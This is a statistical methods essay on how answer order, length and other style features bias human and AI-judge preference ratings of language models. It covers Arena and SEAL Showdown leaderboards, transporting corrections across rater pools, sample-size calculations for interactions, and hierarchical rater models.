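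In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on answers from web-search models differently from votes on ordinary chat. While it studied the difference, it made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking, without style control, the default for search.

### Whether anyone estimates style effects by user group

Scale AI's leaderboard, Showdown, would be a natural place to look for differences between users. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people use a chat application for their own purposes and are occasionally asked to compare the current model's answer with another's. The ranking formula includes terms for position, for whether a model was already part of the conversation, and for differences in length, markdown and loading time. The company also knows its users' education, age group and continent.

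Length was strongly related to the votes. The left answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The report gives one set of style effects for all users, and Arena's descriptions of style control don't give estimates by user group either. If students and lawyers react differently to length, neither source would show it.

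Loading time is hard to classify as purely presentation or purely quality. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but adds that a factor missing from the formula could explain the preference. Models that reason before answering are slower, and their answers may be better. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh. Adding random delays to identical answers would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of reasoning.

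Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, examined Showdown votes by profession, sorting users into 12 professions by the job titles on their résumés. Adding profession to a model that already included the style terms improved the fit by 393, on a scale where chance alone would give about 209. After they adjusted for the topic of the prompt, the improvement was 305, still far more than chance would explain. Among 32,535 comparisons of answers to coding questions, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did.

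This is good evidence that people in different professions vote differently, but not that they react differently to style. Gu and colleagues report the models' scores by profession, but not style effects by profession. Differences in style effects could explain some of the differences in scores. In the invented example, casual users and engineers agree that X and Y are equally good apart from length, but subtracting the same length bonus for both groups makes it look as if casual users prefer X and engineers prefer Y.

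The professions also ask different questions. Gu and colleagues classified 61% of medical professionals' questions about medicine and 51% of legal professionals' questions about law as highly difficult. Adjusting for broad topics doesn't remove this difference, because a surgeon planning an operation and a runner with a sore knee both ask about health.

Arena Expert has a similar problem. Arena introduced this leaderboard in November 2025, using the 5.5% of prompts that showed the greatest depth of reasoning and specificity. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models on these prompts and on general ones, with style control applied to both. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored 1460 and 1465 on general prompts, but Claude led by 1545 to 1440 on expert prompts. LMArena attributes the clearer separation to experts' higher standards.

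However, the leaderboard filters by prompt, not by rater, so it can include a student who pastes in a graduate-level exam question and leave out a professor who asks for a recipe. People who write expert prompts are probably more expert on average, but their questions are different too. Claude might simply be better at hard questions, and then non-experts would also prefer its answers to those questions. To isolate the effect of expertise, Arena would have to show the same answers to experts and non-experts. Until it does, a style effect estimated from expert prompts won't reliably show how experts react to style.

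### When a correction carries over

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often need to apply a result from one population to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that their colleagues tend to list reasons why this might fail but rarely state the conditions under which it would work. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect may differ there. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can estimate the overall effect in New York by weighting each age group's effect by its share of the city's population.

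The same calculation works for raters:

order effect in pool B = sum over kinds of rater of (share in pool B × order effect in pool A)

Suppose the order effect is 12 points for new raters and 2 points for experienced ones. In pool A, 80% of raters are new, so the overall effect is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points. In pool B, 20% are new, so it is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points. If a developer applies pool A's 10-point correction to pool B, an error of +4 becomes −6, which is worse than making no correction. Reweighting the two effects by pool B's mix of raters gives the correct 4 points.

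Experience is an *effect modifier* here, meaning a characteristic of raters on which the size of the effect depends. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, set out the conditions for applying an effect elsewhere. For raters, they amount to the following:

- The developer has recorded every effect modifier that differs between the pools.
- Pool A contains every kind of rater found in pool B.
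- Raters of the same kind react in the same way in both pools.
- The presentation is the same in both pools.

*Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) calls transportability probably the most important assumption because it requires researchers to record all the relevant effect modifiers. Suppose the order effect depends on whether raters use phones, not on their experience. The effect is 17 points for raters on phones and 2 points for everyone else. In pool A, two thirds of new raters use phones and no experienced raters do, so new raters average 12 points and experienced ones 2, as before. If everyone in pool B uses a desktop computer, the true effect there is 2 points, but reweighting by experience still gives 4.

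Reweighting a result can also do more harm than copying it unchanged. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the difference in skills has no bearing on the treatment's effect, and the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. Similarly, suppose a platform gives raters an "experienced" badge after 1,000 tasks in pool A but after 100 in pool B. The raters are equally practised in both pools, but 20% have the badge in pool A and 80% in pool B. If the true order effect is 10 points in both pools, copying pool A's result to pool B gives the right answer, while reweighting it by the badge gives 4 points.

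Badge counts alone can't show which calculation is right, because they would look the same whether pool B's raters are more practised or its badge is easier to earn. The developer has to know how each platform awards badges. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude more generally that these questions are causal, so statistics on the two populations can't settle them without knowledge of how the differences arose.

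Reweighting pool A's ratings can't account for a kind of rater that pool A lacks. Suppose doctors make up 20% of pool B and none of pool A, and the average effect among the rest of pool B is 4 points. The non-doctors contribute 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points to pool B's average. If the doctors' average effect could be anything between −20 and +20 points, they contribute between −4 and +4 points, so the average effect across pool B lies between −0.8 and 7.2 points.

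The lack of experts among crowdworkers is a serious obstacle to using their results to correct experts' labels. Degtiar and Rose point out that an adjustment cannot use the characteristic that separates the two populations, such as hospital type when a result from teaching hospitals is applied to community clinics. If expertise itself changes the order effect, a crowd without experts provides no information about that change. Reweighting the crowd's results would work only if expertise mattered solely through characteristics that vary within both pools, such as practice at rating or the device people use. The studies of philosophers and estate agents give little reason to assume this.

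The calculation can be wrong even for identical raters if the two pools use different screens. Two answers that appear side by side on a desktop computer may appear one above the other on a phone, so "first" refers to a different position. The size of the effect also depends on the answers, because the same shift in log-odds produces a larger percentage-point effect when two answers are close in quality. If pool B compares closer answers than pool A, its new raters may have an effect above 12 points. A developer can account for this by measuring the effect separately for close and clear-cut pairs and reweighting the pairs as well as the raters.

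The choice between an absolute and a relative scale affects which differences a developer has to adjust for. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which over five years cut the risk of stroke by 8 percentage points among people at moderate risk and by 0.6 points among people at mild risk. The relative reduction was 40% in both groups.

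Colnet and colleagues show that percentage-point differences are easier to carry over in one respect. A population's percentage-point effect is the average of its subgroups' effects, weighted by their shares, which is why the calculation with new and experienced raters works. Odds ratios and log-odds don't have this property. Suppose half of a pool chooses the first of two equal answers 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Their log-odds are 2.2 and 0, which average to 1.1, or 75%, but the pool actually chooses the first answer 70% of the time. With effects as small as 12 and 2 points the discrepancy is negligible, but a developer who wants a pool's overall effect should average the percentages before converting to log-odds.

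### A weaker conclusion that needs no borrowing

A developer who can't meet these conditions can still learn something from pool B's own labels. Goldin and Reck give a method for cases where each person makes a choice under only one frame. It requires that frames are assigned at random, that people who would choose the same option under both frames really prefer it, and that a frame never pushes anyone away from the option it favors. For order effects, the last condition means that nobody chooses whichever answer comes second.

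In the earlier example, 70% of crowdworkers chose A when it came first and 50% chose it when it came second. If no crowdworker would pick whichever answer comes second, the 50% who chose A in second place would also have chosen it in first place, and the 30% who chose B when A came first would have chosen B in either order. The remaining 20% choose whichever answer comes first. Among the 80% who are consistent, A's share is 50 / 80 = 62.5%.

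The labels don't show whether the other 20%, who follow position, prefer A or B. The share of the whole pool that prefers A could be anywhere from 50%, if they all prefer B, to 70%, if they all prefer A. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, which is correct only if exactly half of the position-followers prefer A.

The same method works for the experts, who chose A 62% of the time when it came first and 66% when it came second. If no expert chooses whichever answer comes first, between 62% and 66% of experts prefer A. This range lies within the crowd's range of 50% to 70%, so the two pools may have the same tastes. The developer reaches this conclusion without applying either pool's order effect to the other.

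To narrow the range, we need to know how raters' susceptibility to position is related to their preferences. If the position-followers have the same preferences as everyone else, then 62.5% of the whole crowd prefers A, but Goldin and Reck warn that the two groups' preferences often differ. In their data on company pension plans, employees' sensitivity to whether enrolment was the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol.

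One solution is to assume that position-followers have the same tastes as the consistent raters in their own group, but not necessarily those in other groups. Suppose half the crowdworkers are new and choose A 60% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The experienced half choose it 80% and 70% of the time. Among consistent raters, A's share is 30 / 70 = 43% for new raters and 70 / 90 = 78% for experienced raters. Under this assumption, averaging the two groups gives 60.3% for the whole crowd.

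Goldin and Reck's other solution is to change how susceptible people are without changing what they want, for example through time pressure. Suppose a minimum reading time changes the crowd's figures from 70% and 50% to 66% and 54%. The consistent share rises from 80% to 88%, and the share who consistently choose A rises from 50% to 54%. Half of the 8% of raters who became consistent therefore prefer A. If the remaining 12% have the same tastes as those 8%, then 54 + 6 = 60% of the whole crowd prefers A. Susceptibility may be hard to reduce, since telling Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants to reflect did not reduce their order effects.

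All these calculations fail if some people move against the frame. The next table gives three ways to divide the crowd that all produce the observed 70% and 50%.

| | Nobody moves against the frame | 10% do | 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Always choose B | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Choose whichever comes first | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Choose whichever comes second | 0% | 10% | 30% |
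| A's share among consistent raters | 62.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Possible share of the pool that prefers A | 50–70% | 40–80% | 20–100% |

Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring such people moves the estimate for consistent raters towards one half. The 62.5% is therefore a minimum, and the developer can still conclude that most consistent raters prefer A. The developer can conclude much less about the whole pool. In the last column, up to 80% of raters might prefer B, even though A wins at least half the votes in both orders.

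Combining pools can cause this failure by making the estimate look more precise than it is. With five experts to every crowdworker, A wins 63.3% of the time in either position, because the crowdworkers' shift towards the first answer cancels out the experts' shift towards the second. The method would therefore classify every rater as consistent and estimate that exactly 63.3% prefer A. Applying it to each pool separately and then combining the results gives a range of 60% to 66.7%.

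Even within a uniform pool, random choices can make some raters appear to move against the frame. Suppose each crowdworker chooses afresh each time, with a 70% chance of choosing A when it comes first and a 50% chance when it comes second. If those choices are independent, 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of crowdworkers would choose B when A comes first and A when it comes second. Goldin and Reck's narrow range therefore suits raters with settled opinions better than raters whose answers to the same question might change from day to day.

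## How to measure the interaction, and when it can be ignored

Measuring the order effect in both pools makes most of these assumptions unnecessary. This requires a *crossed design*, in which both pools judge the same pairs of answers in both orders, with random assignment within each pool to determine who sees which order.

### The crossed design

Suppose a developer has 392 pairs of answers that are close in quality. Two crowdworkers and two experts judge each pair with answer A first, and two other people from each pool judge it with answer B first. Each of the four combinations of pool and order then has 784 comparisons.

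Both pools need to rate the same pairs because the size of an order effect depends on the answers. If one pair produces an unusually large effect in both pools, the excess cancels when the developer subtracts one pool's order effect from the other's. To also measure how well each pool discriminates between better and worse answers, the developer needs some pairs with a known better answer, made, for example, by planting a factual error in one of two identical answers.

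| Shortcut | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| Each pool sees only one order | How much of the gap comes from the raters and how much from the order |
| Only one pool sees both orders | The order effect in the other pool |
| The pools judge different pairs | Whether the raters or the pairs make the order effects differ |
| Raters choose their own screen | Whether the screen changes choices or attracts different people |
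| All pairs are nearly equal | How well each pool discriminates |
| Each rater judges only one pair | Whether raters within a pool lean in opposite directions |

Another shortcut is to show each pair in only one order, but as with HelpSteer2-Preference, this can't separate position from quality. For this reason, *JEV versus LLMs* does not compare its position effects with those of earlier models that ran in a single order. *DIAL* proves that overlapping comparisons can sometimes separate the two. If model X appears before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z, then adding the log-odds of X over Y to those of Y over Z and subtracting those of X over Z cancels the quality scores and leaves the order shift b. The method assumes that b is the same for every pair, and it needs at least three linked items, so it fails if each prompt has just two answers with their own scores.

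Overlapping comparisons can't do the same for the effect of length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider a model with a quality score for every answer and a bonus for wordy answers. Raising the quality of all wordy answers and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In 48 sets of verdicts from AI judges, the model therefore fitted equally well whatever the bonus, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Showing the same content in a plain and a wordy version solves the problem. (Arena's style control avoids this particular problem because it scores models, whose answers vary in length.)

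### How many comparisons it takes

When raters choose A about half the time, a single choice has a standard deviation of 0.5. With N independent comparisons split equally between the two orders, the estimated order effect has a standard error of 1/√N. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a 10-point order effect with that probability therefore requires (2.8 / 0.1)² = 784 comparisons.

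The interaction is the difference between two order effects, each measured on half the data, so its standard error is 2/√N. If the standard error doubles, four times as many comparisons are needed to get the same precision.

| What the developer wants to detect | Total comparisons |
|---|---|
| Order effect of 10 points | 784 |
| Interaction of 24 points | 545 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 3,136 |
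| Interaction of 5 points | 12,544 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, multiplies this factor of 4 by another 4 because he assumes the interaction is half the size of the average effect. Order effects of 12.5 and 7.5 points, for example, average 10 and differ by 5. If the effects are 15 and 5 points instead, the interaction is as large as the average effect, and detecting it takes only 4 times as many observations. The 24-point interaction between crowdworkers and experts in the invented example is easier to detect than a 10-point order effect.

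A study with 784 comparisons has only a 10% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. Gelman's simulation also shows that statistically significant results from such a study exaggerate the effect more than threefold, so here they would average about 17 points instead of 5.

Some researchers skip the test and check whether the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024) and most of GPT-4.1-mini's on 17 of 29 (p = 0.458). The paper treats this as an important difference between the two judges, but comparing 21 with 17 directly gives a z of about 1.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

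Experts usually supply fewer labels than crowdworkers, and extra crowd labels can't make up for this. Even if the crowd's order effect were known exactly, detecting a 10-point interaction would take 784 expert comparisons. Wu and Aji had 200, which gave them about a one-in-three chance of detecting an interaction of that size. With their 5,280 crowd comparisons and the share of ties they observed, they would have needed about 720 expert comparisons.

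These figures assume that every comparison is independent. In practice each rater makes many, and raters differ in their order effects, so part of the uncertainty depends on which raters happen to take part. If the true order effects within each pool have a standard deviation of D (as a fraction) and each rater makes m comparisons, the required total grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × D²

The next table applies this to a 10-point interaction, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each pool.

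| Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Raters in both pools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| 10 | 4,265 | 427 |
| 50 | 9,283 | 186 |
| 200 | 28,099 | 141 |

The study needs at least 126 raters, or 63 per pool, to reach 80% power, no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. A developer with 20 experts can't reach that power by having each expert make more comparisons.

### A model for raters within pools

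A *hierarchical model* describes individual raters and their pools together. Let d be the quality of the first answer minus the quality of the second. For rater r:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = s_r × d + b_r

b_r ~ Normal(B, T²)

log(s_r) ~ Normal(M, U²)

The symbol ~ means that each rater's value is drawn from the distribution on the right. Each pool has its own B, T, M and U. B is the pool's average order shift, and T is the spread of shifts among its members. M and U are the average and spread of the logarithm of discrimination, which is used to keep discrimination positive. The interaction in log-odds is the crowd's B minus the experts' B. Because the units of quality are arbitrary, the developer can set M to 0 for the crowd.

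If the pools have different tastes, the model also needs separate quality scores for each pool. Otherwise, disagreement between the pools will look like poor ability to tell outputs apart. Pairs with a planted error then keep the two pools' quality scales comparable, provided both pools care about the error equally.

The model estimates each rater's shift by *partial pooling*, a compromise between the rater's own choices and the pool's average. Approximately:

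estimated shift = w × rater's own figure + (1 − w) × pool average, where w = T² / (T² + V)

V is the sampling variance of the rater's own figure. Suppose a pool has an average shift of 0.4 and a spread T of 0.4. One rater chooses the first of two equally good answers 8 times out of 10, a log-odds of 1.39. Ten choices are weak evidence (V = 0.63), so the weight w is 0.20 and the estimate shrinks to 0.60. For a rater who chooses the first answer 80 times out of 100, w is 0.72 and the estimate is 1.11.

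*Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) also gives each annotator a position bias, but assumes it is exactly zero for most of them. Its linear model adds up the difference in common scores, the annotator's personal preferences, the position bias and noise. Fitting starts with the common ranking alone, then adds individual terms, beginning with the annotators who show the strongest evidence of deviating. It stops when further terms no longer improve predictions on held-out choices.

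The method found several extreme cases. Among 94 volunteers who judged which of two faces was older, one clicked left 191 times and right 9 times, while another clicked right in 270 of 360 comparisons. Of the ten annotators with the strongest evidence of bias in one part of an image-quality task, seven always clicked left and the other three almost always did. The left button turned out to be the default choice. This looks like an interaction within a single pool, since the default mainly affected annotators who weren't paying attention.

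HodgeRank is good at finding such people, though it tends to miss those who cast few votes. It has no term for a mild lean shared by a whole pool of raters, or for discrimination. The hierarchical model includes both, but it assumes that individual shifts follow a bell curve, which fits badly if most raters are unbiased and a few always click left. A developer could plot the individual shifts to see which of these patterns is closer to the data.

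More recent models contain parts of what is needed. *DIAL* gives each of 21 AI judges its own order shift, but treats people as one pool with no order effect. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) lets the scores of AI models depend on a rater's age, ethnicity and political group, but its equation has no term for the order shift. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses annotator-specific parameters to reduce overfitting in a dataset labelled by clinicians. Ba and colleagues' model comes closest, with a separate shift and discrimination for each AI judge. Extending it to human pools would mainly require adding an average and a spread for each pool.

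### The case for ignoring the interaction

All this effort may be unnecessary if order effects hardly differ between pools, and large studies of other experimental effects suggest that they often don't. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples with repetitions on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated the effects separately for groups such as women, graduates and conservatives. Of 393 comparisons between the two samples, 59 showed a significant difference, and in none were the effects significant in opposite directions. In 25 of the 27 experiments, a joint test found no significant difference between the samples in how the effect varied across groups. (*Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* puts the number of observations at 69,599,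 not the 101,745 responses in the original abstract, but leaves the estimates unchanged.)

*Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated studies of 28 psychological findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Results depended more on the effect being studied than on the sample or setting. Task order and whether people took part in a laboratory or online explained very little of the variation.

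The well-known framing effect in the disease problem is particularly stable. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in an earlier Many Labs project. The difference is statistically clear, but correcting the new result by the old figure would still have removed almost 90% of the effect.

Order effects among human raters can also be small. Wang and colleagues call their 5.1-point gap relatively small and contrast it with figures of 25% to 75% for AI judges in earlier work. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers had an order effect of 1.1 points. If both rater pools being compared have order effects within 5 points of zero, the interaction cannot exceed 10 points.

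Even large order effects may not change the conclusion that matters. In *JEV versus LLMs*, reversing the order changed almost 9% of winners, yet the final scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines whether AI models prefer their own writing, position decided a median of 40% of the items, but removing those items changed the average preference for a model's own text only from −0.026 to −0.025. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* finds that balancing the order of scores clearly improved agreement with people only for strongly biased judges.

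Unnecessary corrections can also reduce accuracy. Xu, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with no bias and used two models to identify the five best answers out of 30. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model identified 86% of them, while the model that also estimated a bias identified 79%. Correcting each pool separately adds more numbers to estimate, often from few labels.

### Replies

The samples in these studies were less varied than rater pools. Coppock and colleagues compared groups of people from the general public who all answered online, so their results provide little evidence about doctors or professional raters. They also left out experiments designed mainly for measurement. In Many Labs 2, participants came mostly from universities and Mechanical Turk, and every site followed the same protocol. *Under my umbrella* points out that direct replications of this kind give estimates of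 variation near the low end of the possible range. Labelling companies, by contrast, differ in their instructions, pay and screens as well as their raters.

Good average agreement can also hide exceptions. Coppock and colleagues found 59 significant differences, which is 15% of their comparisons, when chance alone would give about 5%. In Many Labs 2, 11 of the 28 effects varied significantly between samples. One had a spread above 0.20 standard deviations, and nine had spreads of around 0.10, which Klein and colleagues call slight. But near a 50% choice rate, 0.10 standard deviations is about 4.5 percentage points. Two samples chosen at random would then typically differ by about 6 points, which is more than the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference.

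Human order effects are not always small. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side was correct. In debates with no deliberate bias, judges chose the correct side 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. This 43-point difference comes from only 72 judgments, and judging a debate differs from comparing two answers side by side. But in a larger set of debates with a deliberately biased side, judges chose that side 16.6 percentage points more often when it spoke first (95% interval 5.5 to 27.6).

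There is much less reason to ignore the interaction for AI raters. Across the 27 runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the share choosing the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, so order effects ranged from −78 to +85 points. Two runs of GPT-3.5 on the same task and day chose the first text 11% and 49% of the time, so even a single model may need a new measurement for each run.

Finally, a study may be too small to detect an interaction. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, simulated the Many Labs 2 comparison of Western and less Western countries. If an effect of typical size in the United States disappeared completely in the most culturally distant countries, the comparison would have detected the difference 28% of the time. If the effect only halved, the comparison would have detected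 the difference 4% of the time. Coppock and colleagues also warn that some of their tests may have had little power.

Showing that an interaction is negligible takes more data than detecting a large one. If the true interaction is zero, a developer needs about 13,700 independent comparisons for an 80% chance that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

### When to use a separate correction

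A developer rarely has that many expert labels and has to choose a correction anyway. The crowd's correction is precise but may be wrong for experts, while the experts' own correction is right on average but noisy. The average squared error of each is:

- crowd's correction: (difference between the pools)² + sampling variance of the crowd's estimate
- experts' own correction: sampling variance of the experts' estimate

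The experts' own correction is therefore better when the squared difference between the pools exceeds the extra sampling variance from using the smaller pool.

Suppose the true order effect is 10 points for the crowd and 4 points for experts, a difference of 6 points. With 10,000 crowd comparisons, the crowd's estimate has a standard error of 1 point and a variance of 1. With 200 expert comparisons, the experts' estimate has a variance of 50. A separate correction for experts is then better only if the two effects differ by more than √(50 − 1) = 7 points, so here it is worse. With 1,000 expert comparisons, the variance falls to 10 and the threshold to √(10 − 1) = 3 points, so the separate correction is better.

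| Correction for experts' labels | Typical error, 200 expert comparisons | Typical error, 1,000 expert comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's correction | 6.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Experts' own correction | 7.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Best weighted average of the two | 4.6 points | 2.8 points |
| No correction | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

With 200 expert comparisons, making no correction is best, because the experts' true effect is smaller than the error in any of the corrections. With 1,000, the weighted average is best. It puts 79% of the weight on the experts' own estimate, following the same principle as partial pooling. Choosing the weight requires knowing roughly how much pools usually differ. Two pools are too few to estimate this with any precision, but a developer who has measured five or ten could estimate it.

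*DIAL* has a similar rule for using AI judges' preferences when human labels are scarce. Ranking 20 models from human labels alone requires estimating 19 numbers, while rescaling the AI judges' shared ranking requires estimating one. Using the AI ranking is better when the number of human comparisons times the extra prediction penalty it adds per comparison is below 9. The penalty must therefore be below 0.045 with 200 human comparisons and below 0.003 with 3,200.

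In practice, the developer doesn't know the true difference between the pools. Sampling error inflates the observed squared difference, on average, by the sum of the two sampling variances, so the developer can subtract that sum before applying the rule. When the alternative is a shared correction estimated from both pools' labels together, the rule's threshold is also that sum. The developer would then use separate corrections when the observed difference is more than √2, or about 1.4, standard errors. This cutoff is less strict than the usual 1.96 for statistical significance. If the pools are identical, the observed difference will still exceed it about 16% of the time.

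The order effects for Wu and Aji's experts and crowdworkers differed by 1.6 standard errors, so by the rule, correcting each group separately is slightly better than using one correction for both. But the experts' order effect was only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so correcting their labels would be about as good as leaving them alone.
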